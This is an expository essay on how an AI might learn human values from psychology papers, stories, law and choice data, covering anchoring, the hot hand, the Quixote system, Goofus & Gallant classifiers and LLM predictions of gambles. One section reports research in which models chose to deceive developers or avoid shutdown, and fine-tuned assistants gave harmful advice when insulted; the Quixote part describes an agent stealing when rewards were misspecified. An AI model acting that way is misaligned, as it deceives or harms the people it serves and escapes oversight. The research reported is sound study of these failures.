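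Whether the effect counts as a bias also depends on what the participants believed. Yoon and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with social security numbers in which 34% and 15% of participants said they considered the number informative. If they really thought so, they had a false belief, and an AI could help by explaining where the number came from. But those who considered the number informative were more influenced by it in only one of the two experiments, so false belief probably isn't the whole explanation.

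### Whether the effect is real

A label is of little use if the effect it describes doesn't exist. In one large replication project, researchers repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples. Several effects did not replicate, but the effect of anchoring on factual estimates was stronger than in the original study. In a typical anchoring experiment, people said whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than either 70 or 2,000 miles, and then guessed its length, which is 2,320 miles. The median guess was 300 miles after the low number and 1,500 after the high one.

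The evidence that anchoring changes what people will pay is less consistent:

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the number | Products with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and others, 2003 | 55 MBA students | Social security number | 6 of 6 |
| Bergman and others, 2010 | 116 undergraduates | Social security number | 5 of 6 |
| Fudenberg and others, 2012 | 78 undergraduates | Computer | 0 of 6 |
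| Yoon and colleagues, first experiment | 116 undergraduates | Social security number or cards | 5 of 6 |
| Yoon and colleagues, second experiment | 82 undergraduates | Cards | 4 of 6 |

Yoon and colleagues tried to find out why the 2012 experiment had failed. They compared social security digits with numbers that students drew from a deck of cards, and they compared students recruited in class with students recruited by email. They told one group that the task was a class exercise and another that it was an experiment. None of these changes made a detectable difference. In a third experiment, with 216 students, each product had its own number, and about half of the students first recalled what they had paid for similar things. The number affected their prices whether or not they had recalled earlier purchases.

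Across 30 product tests from five experiments, the average correlation between the number and the price people offered was 0.27. This correlation accounts for about 7% of the variation in price (0.27² ≈ 0.07), so most of the variation has other causes, presumably including taste. The results also differ between experiments by more than chance can easily explain.

The chocolates, Armstrong's favourite example, are one of the weaker cases. They were the only product without a significant effect in Yoon and colleagues' first experiment. One likely reason is that few students would pay much for them. A price of $25 was at the 91st percentile of their offers and $75 at the 99th, so most of the numbers were too high to be plausible prices, and raising them further made little difference. Across the experiments, the effect was stronger when the numbers covered more of the range that people were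 willing to pay. The numbers in the 2012 experiment covered the least of that range, which explains only part of its failure.

Researchers may also publish their successful experiments and not their failed ones. Yoon and colleagues checked for this using p-values, which measure how often a result at least as strong would occur if there were no effect. Results with a p-value below 0.05 usually count as significant. If there were no real effect, about half of the significant results should have p-values below 0.025, but in these experiments 24 of the 26 did. Selective publication is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, though they acknowledge that some gradual forms of selection can produce a similar pattern.

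An AI could weight papers by whether independent experiments have replicated their results. Suppose that one in ten of the effects that psychologists test for is real, and that an experiment detects an effect 80% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. Of 1,000 experiments, 80 would then detect a real effect and 45 would give false alarms, so an effect detected once would have a 64% chance of being real. If a second, independent experiment also detected it, the probability would rise to 97%, and if the second experiment didn't, the probability would fall to 27%. An AI that only counted how many papers mention an effect would miss this difference, because most of those papers don't test the effect again.

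Even this calculation treats an effect as either real or not. For anchoring, the AI would need to learn how much the effect varies in size and when it is weak. Otherwise it might "correct" a buyer's price that the anchor had hardly influenced.

### The hot hand

Replication can't reveal a mistake that every replication repeats. Basketball players and fans have long believed in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985, psychologists analysed shooting records, found no sign of it and called the belief an illusion. The belief became a standard example of people seeing patterns in chance events, until the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a statistical error in the original analysis.

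The error is easiest to see with a player who takes only three shots and makes each with a probability of one half, whatever happened before. There are eight equally likely records. For each one, we can look at the shots that come straight after a hit and calculate what share of them are hits too:

| Record | Shots that follow a hit | Share that are hits |
|---|---|---|
| Hit, hit, hit | 2 | 100% |
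| Hit, hit, miss | 2 | 50% |
| Hit, miss, hit | 1 | 0% |
| Hit, miss, miss | 1 | 0% |
| Miss, hit, hit | 1 | 100% |
| Miss, hit, miss | 1 | 0% |
| Miss, miss, hit | 0 | – |
| Miss, miss, miss | 0 | – |

The average of the six percentages is about 42%, although the player's true chance of a hit after a hit is 50%. If we pool the shots instead, four of the eight that follow a hit are hits, which is 50%. The average per record is too low because it gives every record equal weight, even though a record with several hits in a row contributes more shots.

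The distortion shrinks as records get longer, but it remains in records of realistic length. An analyst who expects a player without a hot hand to average 50% after a hit will therefore set the standard too high. Equal averages after hits and after misses are evidence that a player has a hot hand, even though the player appears not to have one.

Suppose a coach tells her team to pass to whoever has just scored. An AI that had taken the 1985 conclusion as roughly true would have classified her belief as a bias and advised her against acting on it, even though the belief may have been correct. It might also have inferred that anyone who still passed to the player on a streak must want something other than to win. New shooting records would not have corrected the AI if it had analysed them in the same way. To find the mistake, it would have had to check the reasoning in the paper. (Fans may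 still overestimate the hot hand. Believing in a real effect and exaggerating its size are different errors, and only the second would still deserve a label.)

AI systems that are good at mathematics could improve on the instruction to take papers as roughly true by recalculating what each analysis should give if there were no effect. This needs no knowledge of what anyone values, because whether the hot hand exists is a question about the world. Whether anchoring is an error can't be checked in the same way.

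### Which standard of rationality to apply

Psychologists who agree on the results of an experiment can still disagree about whether the participants made a mistake. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described anchoring in 1974, compared people's judgements with the rules of logic, probability and rational choice, and treated systematic departures as biases. Gerd Gigerenzer, who has criticised this approach for decades, judges a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths argue for resource rationality, the view that thinking uses up limited time and mental capacity, so a rational person makes the best use of both.

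Kahneman and Tversky explained anchoring by proposing that people start from a number they have been given and adjust their answer until it seems plausible, but stop too soon. Lieder and Griffiths argue that stopping early can be the right thing to do. Suppose a buyer starts $16 away from the price she would name after unlimited thought. Each further step of thinking halves the remaining distance and takes effort she values at $1.50. For simplicity, suppose also that each dollar of error costs her a dollar. She should then stop after three steps, while still $2 away, because a fourth step would reduce her error by only $1.

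| Steps of thinking | Remaining error | Cost of effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16 | $0 | $16.00 |
| 1 | $8 | $1.50 | $9.50 |
| 2 | $4 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| 3 | $2 | $4.50 | $6.50 |
| 4 | $1 | $6.00 | $7.00 |

She should stop after three steps, even though the number still shifts her price by $2. That shift is a bias compared with an ideal chooser, but it isn't a mistake for someone whose thinking takes effort.

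The price experiments offer some support for this view. Yoon and colleagues used dice to choose which students could buy something and which product they could buy, so any single answer was unlikely to matter. Earlier studies found that anchoring was weaker when people had money at stake, as we would expect if people think harder when their answers matter more. However, Yoon and colleagues found no strong evidence that students who did well on a test of careful reflection were less affected by anchoring. A threefold difference in price also seems too large to explain as a sensible saving of effort.

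Gigerenzer's approach suggests another defence, that using such numbers is a good habit that goes wrong only in the laboratory. Consistent with this, in one study figures from judges and prosecutors affected people's judgements more than a layperson's figure from an unrelated criminal case did. But a habit of using informative numbers should weaken when the number is obviously random. Yet in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, numbers that the students had drawn from a deck themselves had about as much effect as social security digits.

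The disagreement may matter less than it seems for an AI trying to learn what the chocolates are worth to the buyer. In the example with the table, both standards imply that she would name the same price if thinking took no effort. But they imply different ways to help her. If her $2 error is simply a bias, the AI should urge her to reconsider. If she stopped because more thought wasn't worth the effort, the AI should instead do the calculation for her or leave her alone.

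There may also be no original price to find, as with Armstrong's chocolate buyer, and Yoon and colleagues interpret the effect of anchoring as evidence for this. An AI that took the whole literature as roughly true would therefore have to accept both that the anchor distorts a person's valuation and that she had no settled valuation to begin with. It could reconcile the two claims by assuming that she has a range of acceptable prices and that the anchor determines which of them she gives, but then no price within the range would be a mistake.

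Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that AI researchers who try to learn human preferences often take rational choice theory for granted. A system built on this theory will tend to interpret any paper as Kahneman and Tversky would, treating departures from the theory as errors, unless its labelled examples include some departures that are not errors.

An AI has to judge separately how reliable the evidence is that an effect exists and how reliable the claim is that the effect is an error. If it is 97% sure that an effect exists but only 60% sure that the effect would be an error, it should be about 58% sure that people are making that error. More replications can raise the first figure almost to 100%, but they can't raise the result above 60%.

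### Who took part

The five price experiments, four in the United States and one in Sweden, used only students as participants. An AI that used the results to advise a 60-year-old employee on her pension would assume that she reacts to irrelevant numbers as a student does when offered a keyboard. Yoon and colleagues mention field experiments that found weak effects or none when people made real payments in natural settings.

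Psychologists often ask people to choose between simple gambles or hypothetical products that differ in only two or three ways, because these choices are easy to measure. Someone deciding whether to change careers weighs many considerations over months, often while talking to people who will be affected. A bias that appears within minutes in a laboratory may disappear or grow worse over those months.

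Narrow samples also affect judgements about what counts as a bias. The study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, suggests that psychologists from different countries might disagree about which behaviour is an error. If most of the papers come from a few countries, an AI will learn those countries' assumptions more thoroughly than others. Repeating an experiment in more places can show whether the effect occurs there, but researchers would also have to ask people there whether they consider it a mistake.

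### Liking, wanting and approving

Psychology also offers distinctions that an AI could use without accepting any verdict about error. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues separate liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge that makes someone seek it out. Some addicts no longer enjoy their drug but still crave it. One proposal for value learning adds approving, which is a person's considered judgement of what she should do, and measures each of the three in its own way:

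- For liking, the AI would classify people's facial expressions and body language, or use questionnaires.
- For wanting, it would apply inverse reinforcement learning to what they do.
- For approving, it would ask them to rate each situation with a number.

Psychology papers add a third measure to Sammy Martin's comparison of what people do with what they approve of. When all three agree, the AI can be more confident that it has understood someone, and when they conflict, it can ask the person about it.

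The AI still has to combine the three. Take someone on a diet who has a sweet tooth, and suppose the measurements, on a scale up to 100, come out as follows:

| Situation | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees cake and eats it | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Sees cake and resists | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Sees no cake | 50 | 50 | 70 |

If only wanting counts, the best situation is the one in which he eats the cake. If only approving counts, it is the one in which he resists. The proposal also considers a rule that penalises large shortfalls on any of the three measures:

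R = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)²

L, W and A are the scores for liking, wanting and approving. The rule gives −8,600 for eating the cake, −14,600 for resisting it and −5,900 for not seeing any, so the AI should keep cake out of his sight. The same measurements can therefore justify buying him a cake, encouraging him to refuse one or hiding it.

The result also depends on the units. A simple average also favours eating the cake, with 60 points against 40 for resisting and about 57 for seeing none. But if the researchers had made the approval scale twice as long, seeing no cake would have scored highest. The AI therefore has to decide how many points of pleasure equal a point of approval before it combines the scores, and facial expressions and questionnaire answers have no common unit that would settle this.

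The proposal suggests asking people how they would like their own conflicting preferences to be combined. This gives a person a say, but her answer is likely to come from what she approves of, so her approval would help decide how much weight approval gets. The proposal also mentions looking for a more complete measure, such as her satisfaction in hindsight, and choosing the combination that best predicts it. For the employee who spends on payday, that would mean trusting her regret the next morning.

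The measure of wanting also has the same weakness as inverse reinforcement learning, so if an irrelevant number makes a buyer offer more for chocolates, the AI will record that she wants them more. The AI could correct this using her facial expression as she eats them, provided the number hasn't also changed how much she enjoys them.

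## Stories and law as evidence of values

Psychologists write about people's wants and errors directly, while novelists, cartoonists and judges mostly show them through particular cases. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) suggested that an AI that understands stories could learn a culture's unstated values. They built a system called Quixote to test this.

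### From stories to a reward

Quixote turns stories into a reward function in five steps:

1. Many people each write a short story about the same task.
2. A program groups sentences with similar meanings into events, such as "withdraw money", and discards sentences that fit no group.
3. From the stories, it works out which events have to come before others and which never occur together. This gives a plot graph, a diagram of all the acceptable orders of events.
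4. It expands the graph into a tree in which every path is a complete story. The AI can then keep track of where it is in a story. Otherwise, if entering a building earned a reward, it might walk in and out forever.
5. The AI practises in a simulated world. It earns a reward whenever it moves a story forward and loses a point for every other step.

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested the later steps on an errand in which an AI has to bring medicine home from a pharmacy, preferably a strong kind that requires a prescription. It can get the prescription from a clinic or a doctor, but each examination fails a quarter of the time. The quickest solution is to steal the medicine. The researchers drew the plot graph by hand instead of collecting stories. The graph allows 213 stories, and each event earns 10 points times the share of stories that contain it.

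After 200,000 practice runs, the AI went to the clinic, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong medicine and went home. If the clinic's examination failed, it went to the bank and then tried the doctor. If that failed too, it bought the weak medicine.

Suppose that half of the stories include buying the strong medicine, which makes this event worth 5 points. Buying takes two steps, asking and paying, while stealing takes only one. Counting just these steps, the AI's choice depends on which actions the program matches with the event:

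| Action that earns the reward | Ask and pay | Steal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 | Buys |
| Neither, because the event is missing | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 | Steals |
| Both, 5 points each | −1 + 5 = 4 | 5 | Steals |
| Both, 5 for paying and 3 for stealing | −1 + 5 = 4 | 3 | Buys |

Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl observed both kinds of failure in *Learning from Stories*. When they removed single events from the tree, the AI still behaved acceptably unless the missing event was withdrawing money or buying one of the medicines, in which case it stole. It could also steal when a program that compares the meanings of words matched "buy strong drugs" with picking them up as well as with purchasing them. A link post about the 2016 paper reproduces a comment by Riedl that Quixote hasn't learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating the stories.

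Harrison and colleagues also asked 83 people to watch recordings and pick the more humanlike behaviour. In 108 comparisons with an AI that was rewarded only for bringing medicine home, people picked Quixote 74 times and the other AI 20 times. In 91 comparisons with behaviour copied from human players, they picked Quixote 14 times and the copied behaviour 42 times. The human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, while Quixote went to the bank between attempts because this was more efficient. These judgements concern how human the behaviour looked, and humanlike behaviour can still be bad.

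In another paper, *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) paid online workers to write stories about a bank robbery. Without the stories, an AI rewarded for getting the money out had the robber open the cash register and leave, without dealing with the teller or the police. The researchers counted this as a failure because it matched none of the stories, and they wanted believable characters for games. The method that discouraged theft in the pharmacy test therefore encouraged it here. Georgia Tech describes Quixote as earning rewards for acting like a story's protagonist and not like its antagonist, so someone has to make a normative assumption about which protagonists are worth imitating.

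### A comic strip with built-in labels

Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, looked for stories whose writers had already made that choice. *Goofus & Gallant* is a comic strip that has run for decades in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly, so each sentence about them comes with a label. The researchers used strips from 1995 to 2017, because manners had changed since the early ones, and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. They trained classifiers on half of the resulting 1,387 sentences and tested them on the other half.

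They then tried the classifiers on two other kinds of text. *Plotto* is a handbook of plot ideas for writers, published in 1928. The other texts were summaries of science fiction series and films, such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. BERT and XLNet, two early language models, did best. The table gives the percentage of sentences they classified correctly:

| Classifier | Comic | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
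|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, without the comic | 61.4 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| BERT, trained on the comic | 90.8 | 74.1 | 65.0 |
| XLNet, trained on the comic | 84.6 | 54.3 | 73.1 |
| BERT, with added examples of the new text | – | 83.8 | 87.4 |
| XLNet, with added examples of the new text | – | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| Always choosing the more common label | about 51 | about 74 | about 63 |

The last row is calculated from the error rates that Frazier and colleagues report, and it makes the transfer look weaker than they suggest. On *Plotto*, BERT was no more accurate than giving every event the same label would be. Its answers did correlate with the correct ones (0.34, where 1 is perfect), so it had learned something, but it needed labels from the new text to become reliable.

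Those labels are also open to question, because the researchers asked online workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. Unexpected generosity is surprising but not wrong, and a politician's broken promise may surprise no one even though it is wrong. The researchers also discarded events on which the workers disagreed too much, which left 555 of 900 from *Plotto* and 445 of 800 from science fiction, so the scores cover only the clearer cases.

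On the comic itself, BERT did better than 20 human participants, who gave the intended answer 81.8% of the time, probably because it had learned the strip's conventions while the participants used their own judgement. Neither had any context beyond the sentence, although the same act can be polite or rude depending on what came before.

Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that someone could swap all the labels and train a classifier to favour bad conduct. This is the problem of R and −R again, since the sentences fit either set of labels. Assuming that Gallant is the one to imitate resolves the ambiguity for all 1,387 sentences, much as Armstrong hoped that a few labels could act as a key to a large body of text. However, this assumption establishes only which character the strip's creators approved of. A follow-up, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*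 (2021), uses the classifier to influence how other AI systems act, and describes Gallant as an exemplary child in Western society when the strips appeared.

BERT and XLNet are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an AI could do this today. Someone would still need to decide whose manners a more capable model should learn.

### Law and precedent

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2022) argues that democratic law is the best source for a whole society's values, because legislators who misjudge public opinion risk losing their seats and their successors can amend what they wrote. He wants AI systems to use the law as information about what people want, and isn't concerned here with punishing systems that break it. For example, a ban on using phones while driving shows that legislators consider the danger greater than the convenience. Nay prefers law to ethics because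 courts can settle legal disputes with recognised authority, while philosophers have no equivalent procedure.

Some laws also reflect judgements about when people make mistakes. Many countries allow people who buy something from a doorstep salesman to cancel within a few days. An AI could take this as evidence that people under pressure agree to things they don't want. But the legislators may have been thinking mainly of dishonest salesmen, in which case the law addresses buyers' false beliefs rather than pressure.

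A rule such as "do not drive faster than 60 miles an hour" is clear, but following it is wrong when the passenger is dying and the hospital is far away. A standard such as "drive reasonably" allows for this case, but an AI can't tell from the wording what counts as reasonable. Precedent, meaning earlier court decisions that guide later ones, can help the AI learn this. A reported case is a labelled example because it describes a situation, what someone did and whether the court accepted it.

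The court usually gives its reasons too, and these indicate which other cases the label covers. If a court excuses the driver with the dying passenger, the verdict alone could fit an exception for trips to hospital, for emergencies or for empty roads. If the judge writes that saving a life outweighed the risk, the exception should also cover someone fleeing a fire, but not someone collecting a routine prescription. A later court might refuse to excuse a driver who raced past a school at closing time, which would add a limit that the first judge had no reason to mention.

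Nay is especially interested in fiduciary duty, the obligation of people such as investment advisers to put their clients' interests before their own. An AI that has more information than the person it serves is in a similar position. Any gain an adviser makes through the relationship belongs to the client unless they have agreed otherwise. If the employee's adviser put her savings into a poor fund to earn a £500 commission, she could claim it. This gives the adviser a reason to tell her about the commission beforehand and ask for her consent, and Nay hopes that AI systems could learn to do the same from many such cases.

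Nay describes law as an engine that converts human values into legible directives. Charlie Steiner objected that whether a directive is legible depends on the reader. People can follow a law because they share the background that the law leaves unstated. An AI may read the same words and do something nobody intended, unless it already tries to follow the spirit of the law in a way people would recognise. This is Armstrong's chicken-and-egg problem applied to statutes. Precedent reduces the problem by adding examples, but the AI also has to interpret the judges' reasons.

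Steiner nevertheless thought legal texts would be good training data, because they show what people value and what vague standards mean in practice. He suggested withholding some decisions, such as all those on one topic or all those after 2021, and testing whether an AI trained on the rest could predict them. Success would be evidence that the AI had learned more than the wording of the cases it had read, but not that it would act on what it had learned.

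### What writers leave out

Even if an AI reads every text as sincere testimony rather than as a speech act, the testimony is selective, because people seldom write about what they consider obvious. Suppose that out of 1,000 visits to a pharmacy, 990 end in payment and 10 in theft, and that people write about one payment in 100 but half of the thefts. They would produce about 10 accounts of paying and 5 of stealing. An AI that treated these accounts as a representative sample would conclude that a third of visits end in theft, when the true figure is 1%.

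Quixote is vulnerable when writers leave out steps, because it scores events by how many stories mention them. If only one writer in ten mentions paying, paying earns 1 point instead of 10. Combining many stories helps if at least one includes the missing step. If none does, the AI may behave as it did when the researchers removed the purchase from the tree.

Another problem with fiction is that plots need conflict. *Plotto* is built on the principle that conflict arises when a purpose meets an obstacle, so its characters get into debt, forge signatures and face accusations far more often than most people do. The book also reflects the prejudices of its time. Frazier and colleagues considered 38% of its 1,462 plot events openly racist or misogynistic and removed them, leaving 900. If an AI had learned from the whole book, its training data would have mixed these prejudices with ordinary behaviour.

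Law is also an incomplete record of people's values. Nay accepts that interest groups influence legislation, but thinks legislation still largely reflects citizens' beliefs. This is less convincing for laws made when many of the people they governed couldn't vote. A lasting compromise may also show who had the power to block a change rather than what most people wanted. Court reports leave out disputes that the parties settled privately. And since law forbids only some of the things people disapprove of, an AI can't infer that nobody minds broken promises between friends just because no law forbids them.

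All of this material overrepresents some cultures. *Goofus & Gallant* is American, and so were the workers who labelled *Plotto*. Frazier and colleagues say that their method could learn other norms from similar collections, but this would require strips or fables with equally clear labels. Adding text from more places would also expose real disagreements, which more reading can't resolve unless someone decides whose view should count.

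### Training on documents about good conduct

Writing about AI is an example of selective reporting, because stories about well-behaved machines tend to be dull. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured how such writing affects a language model. They trained models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), changing only the material about AI. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they removed nearly all writing about AI, along with text about hostile fictional machines, and filled the gap by repeating other text. Two more received the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

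The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which involved something like deceiving its developers or avoiding being shut down. They had written the invented documents to match 2,671 of these questions and kept another 1,503 separate. The figures are the percentages of bad choices:

| Material about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
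| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

Removing the ordinary writing about AI cut bad choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, so what people write about a subject can change how a model behaves. The removed text included technical research on AI risks as well as science fiction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from dramatic stories. Adding good examples worked much better than removing this text. The model also improved on questions without matching documents, so it probably hadn't only memorised answers. The invented documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, as a judge might, but Tice and colleagues didn't test whether these explanations mattered.

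All four models then went through the same further training to become assistants. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and the average loss on tests of general ability was at most 4 percentage points. The effect of bad examples was less predictable, since after the further training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs also made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

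The models in this experiment are small, and they answered multiple-choice questions about how an AI should behave, not about what a person wants. Other language models wrote the invented documents to the researchers' specification. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training on documents can give a model values somebody has already chosen than that an AI can discover values in human writing. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports evidence that documents are especially effective for this compared with example instructions and answers, although the cost of full training ruled out a clean comparison.

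Models can pick up bad conduct from stories in the same way. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, two much larger models, on short invented stories in which one type of character had a distinctive trait, then tested whether the assistant showed that trait in ordinary conversations unrelated to the stories. In one set, a helper gives useful advice until somebody insults him, and then gives advice that sounds helpful but does harm. After training on these stories, the assistant did the same when insulted, although it should have learned only that some people take revenge for insults.

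## What language models learn about human choice from text and from experiments

A language model is trained on many accounts of people's decisions, including bad ones, so it might have learned, without any labels, which mistakes people make. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's predictions with psychologists' records of what thousands of people chose in experiments.

### Predicting choices between gambles

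Liu, Geng and colleagues made this comparison using gambles in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025). A typical problem offers $5 for sure or a 50% chance of $10. They measured rationality by expected value, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability, so these two options are equally good. The human choices came from the choices13k data set, in which at least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The comparison used the 9,831 problems in which participants saw the probabilities and received feedback.

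Liu and colleagues tested five language models that were among the leading ones in 2024. The prompt described two gambling machines and asked which one a person would choose. One version told the model to answer with a single letter. The other told it to think step by step first, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows how closely the predictions matched people's choices and the option with the higher expected value (EV), where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none:

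| Model | Single letter: people | Single letter: EV | Step by step: people | Step by step: EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | – | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. After step-by-step reasoning, all five models predicted more rational choices than people made, and the stronger models overestimated people's rationality the most. Without reasoning, the predictions were noisy. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's single-letter answers. The best fit was a mixture in which people usually treat probabilities correctly but sometimes ignore them completely.

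Reasoning brought the predictions somewhat closer to human choices by this measure, but it also made them too certain. If 65% of people take a gamble, a model that always predicts "gamble" is wrong about the other 35%. GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160 when it reasoned. The error fell to 0.120 when the model was prompted to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each machine, although these percentages still correlated at 0.85 with expected value.

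The prompts may account for part of the result. They stated that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which tells the model what she prefers and makes expected value the obvious answer. They also stated that she would receive a tenth of her winnings as a bonus, and nothing if she lost. Suppose one machine pays $5 for sure and the other is equally likely to pay $20 or take $20. The expected values are $5 and $0, but the expected bonuses are $0.50 and $1. Someone who wants the largest expected bonus should choose the risky machine, but this choice would be counted as irrational when judged by expected value. Some of the human "errors" in problems with losses may therefore have been sensible.

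A variation on the prompt suggests that the models could have done better. When Liu and colleagues described the person as a man or woman of a certain age, GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions correlated with human choices at 0.53 to 0.55. When they replaced the person with a monkey, the correlation rose to 0.63. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational choices than those it predicted for people.

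Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text is partly responsible, because editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books and articles before publication. This would be another case of writers leaving things out, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The models may also have learned what people expect of one another. In an earlier psychology experiment, people predicted that others would be less cautious in some gambles, and less reckless in others, than they really were. Those people too predicted choices that were closer to expected value than the real ones.

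### Inferring wants from choices

The second test ran in the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. In a 2017 experiment, participants read about 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. If someone takes a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four other sweets, she probably likes black ones a lot. If only one bag was available, taking it gives no evidence of what she likes.

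Noisy rationality gives the same ranking. Suppose a black sweet is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to her, every other sweet is worth 2, and β = 1. If she gives up one other sweet for a black one, the probability that the black sweet is worth 3 rises from 50% to 73%. If she gives up two others for it, the probability rises to 85%.

Models could not reliably rank 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues asked about all 1,081 pairs and counted how often each choice won. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking and 0.95 with a rational model's. The human and rational rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with each other. In a harder version, where the bags contained electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation between GPT-4o and people fell to 0.87. This was still higher than GPT-4o's correlation with either of the two best rational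 models, so GPT-4o may share some of the shortcuts that people use.

The two findings are compatible because the tests with gambles compare a model with what people do, while the tests with sweets compare it with what people conclude about someone else. People choose less rationally than they assume others do. A model that has learned this assumption from human writing will therefore interpret choices much as people do but predict them badly.

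An AI that treats choices as evidence of what someone wants can mistake a bias for a preference. Suppose a woman pays $2 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, which is worth $1 on average. If she bought it because she gives small probabilities too much weight, she made a mistake. An observer who assumes she chose well has to conclude that she got at least another dollar's worth of something she values, such as excitement. Human observers would often draw the same conclusion, which would make it look better supported than it is.

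This result is consistent with Armstrong's assumption that people's judgements of one another are informative, but it shows one direction in which those judgements are likely to be wrong. It doesn't show how often they are wrong, because in the experiment with sweets nobody checked the rankings against what the choosers really liked, and Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the same gambles as the models.

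### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer evidence concerns what models choose for themselves. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often several models took a gamble instead of a sure amount. These are the percentages when each question stood alone:

| Model | Gamble has higher EV | Gamble has lower EV | Equal EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 54 | 57 |
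| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 11 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94 | 10 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 6 | 26 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97 | 9 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 3 | 28 |

GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the six models, took more than half of the unfavourable gambles. The newer models mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. When the expected values were equal, they usually took the sure amount, as a cautious person would.

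*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models became more consistent with rational choice theory when they reasoned before answering. They aimed for the highest expected gain even without explicit task instructions, so the goal stated in Liu and colleagues' prompts probably doesn't fully explain what that study found. Models could also depart from expected value when asked. For example, one model concluded that it should gamble but declined because the user wanted it to show fear.

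Other experiments find more resemblance to people. Bini and colleagues (2026) gave models a large set of tests that economists and psychologists had designed to document human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. This fits the idea that false beliefs about probabilities are always errors, whereas disliking risk may not be.

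*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a formula to the risky choices of people and models to estimate separately their attitude to risk, how they weighted probabilities and how consistently they chose. People and most models had similar attitudes to risk and weighted probabilities similarly. But people chose far less consistently between losses than between gains, while several models showed the opposite pattern. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) also found that people in a betting game adjusted their stakes as the odds changed, while models kept to steadier strategies.

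A model may give a humanlike answer only because it has read that answer. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. If heads on the first toss pays $2, the expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on. Each possible toss adds $1, so the total has no limit, yet people offer only modest sums to play. A model could also offer a modest sum, either because it weighs the risk as people do or because it has read about this well-known paradox. To distinguish these explanations, *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) changes the structure of the game and examines whether a model's bids stay coherent.

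These results don't settle what a newer model would predict about people. In Liu and colleagues' tests, models predicted other people's choices in nearly the same way as they made their own. But a model trained on more psychology, or one that follows prompts more closely, could predict choices that differ from its own, just as a person who never gambles may know that her brother buys lottery tickets.

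### Training on ten million choices

If text gives a distorted picture of human choice, researchers can train a model on the choices themselves. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 160 psychology experiments in a data set called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what she saw, which key she pressed and what happened next.

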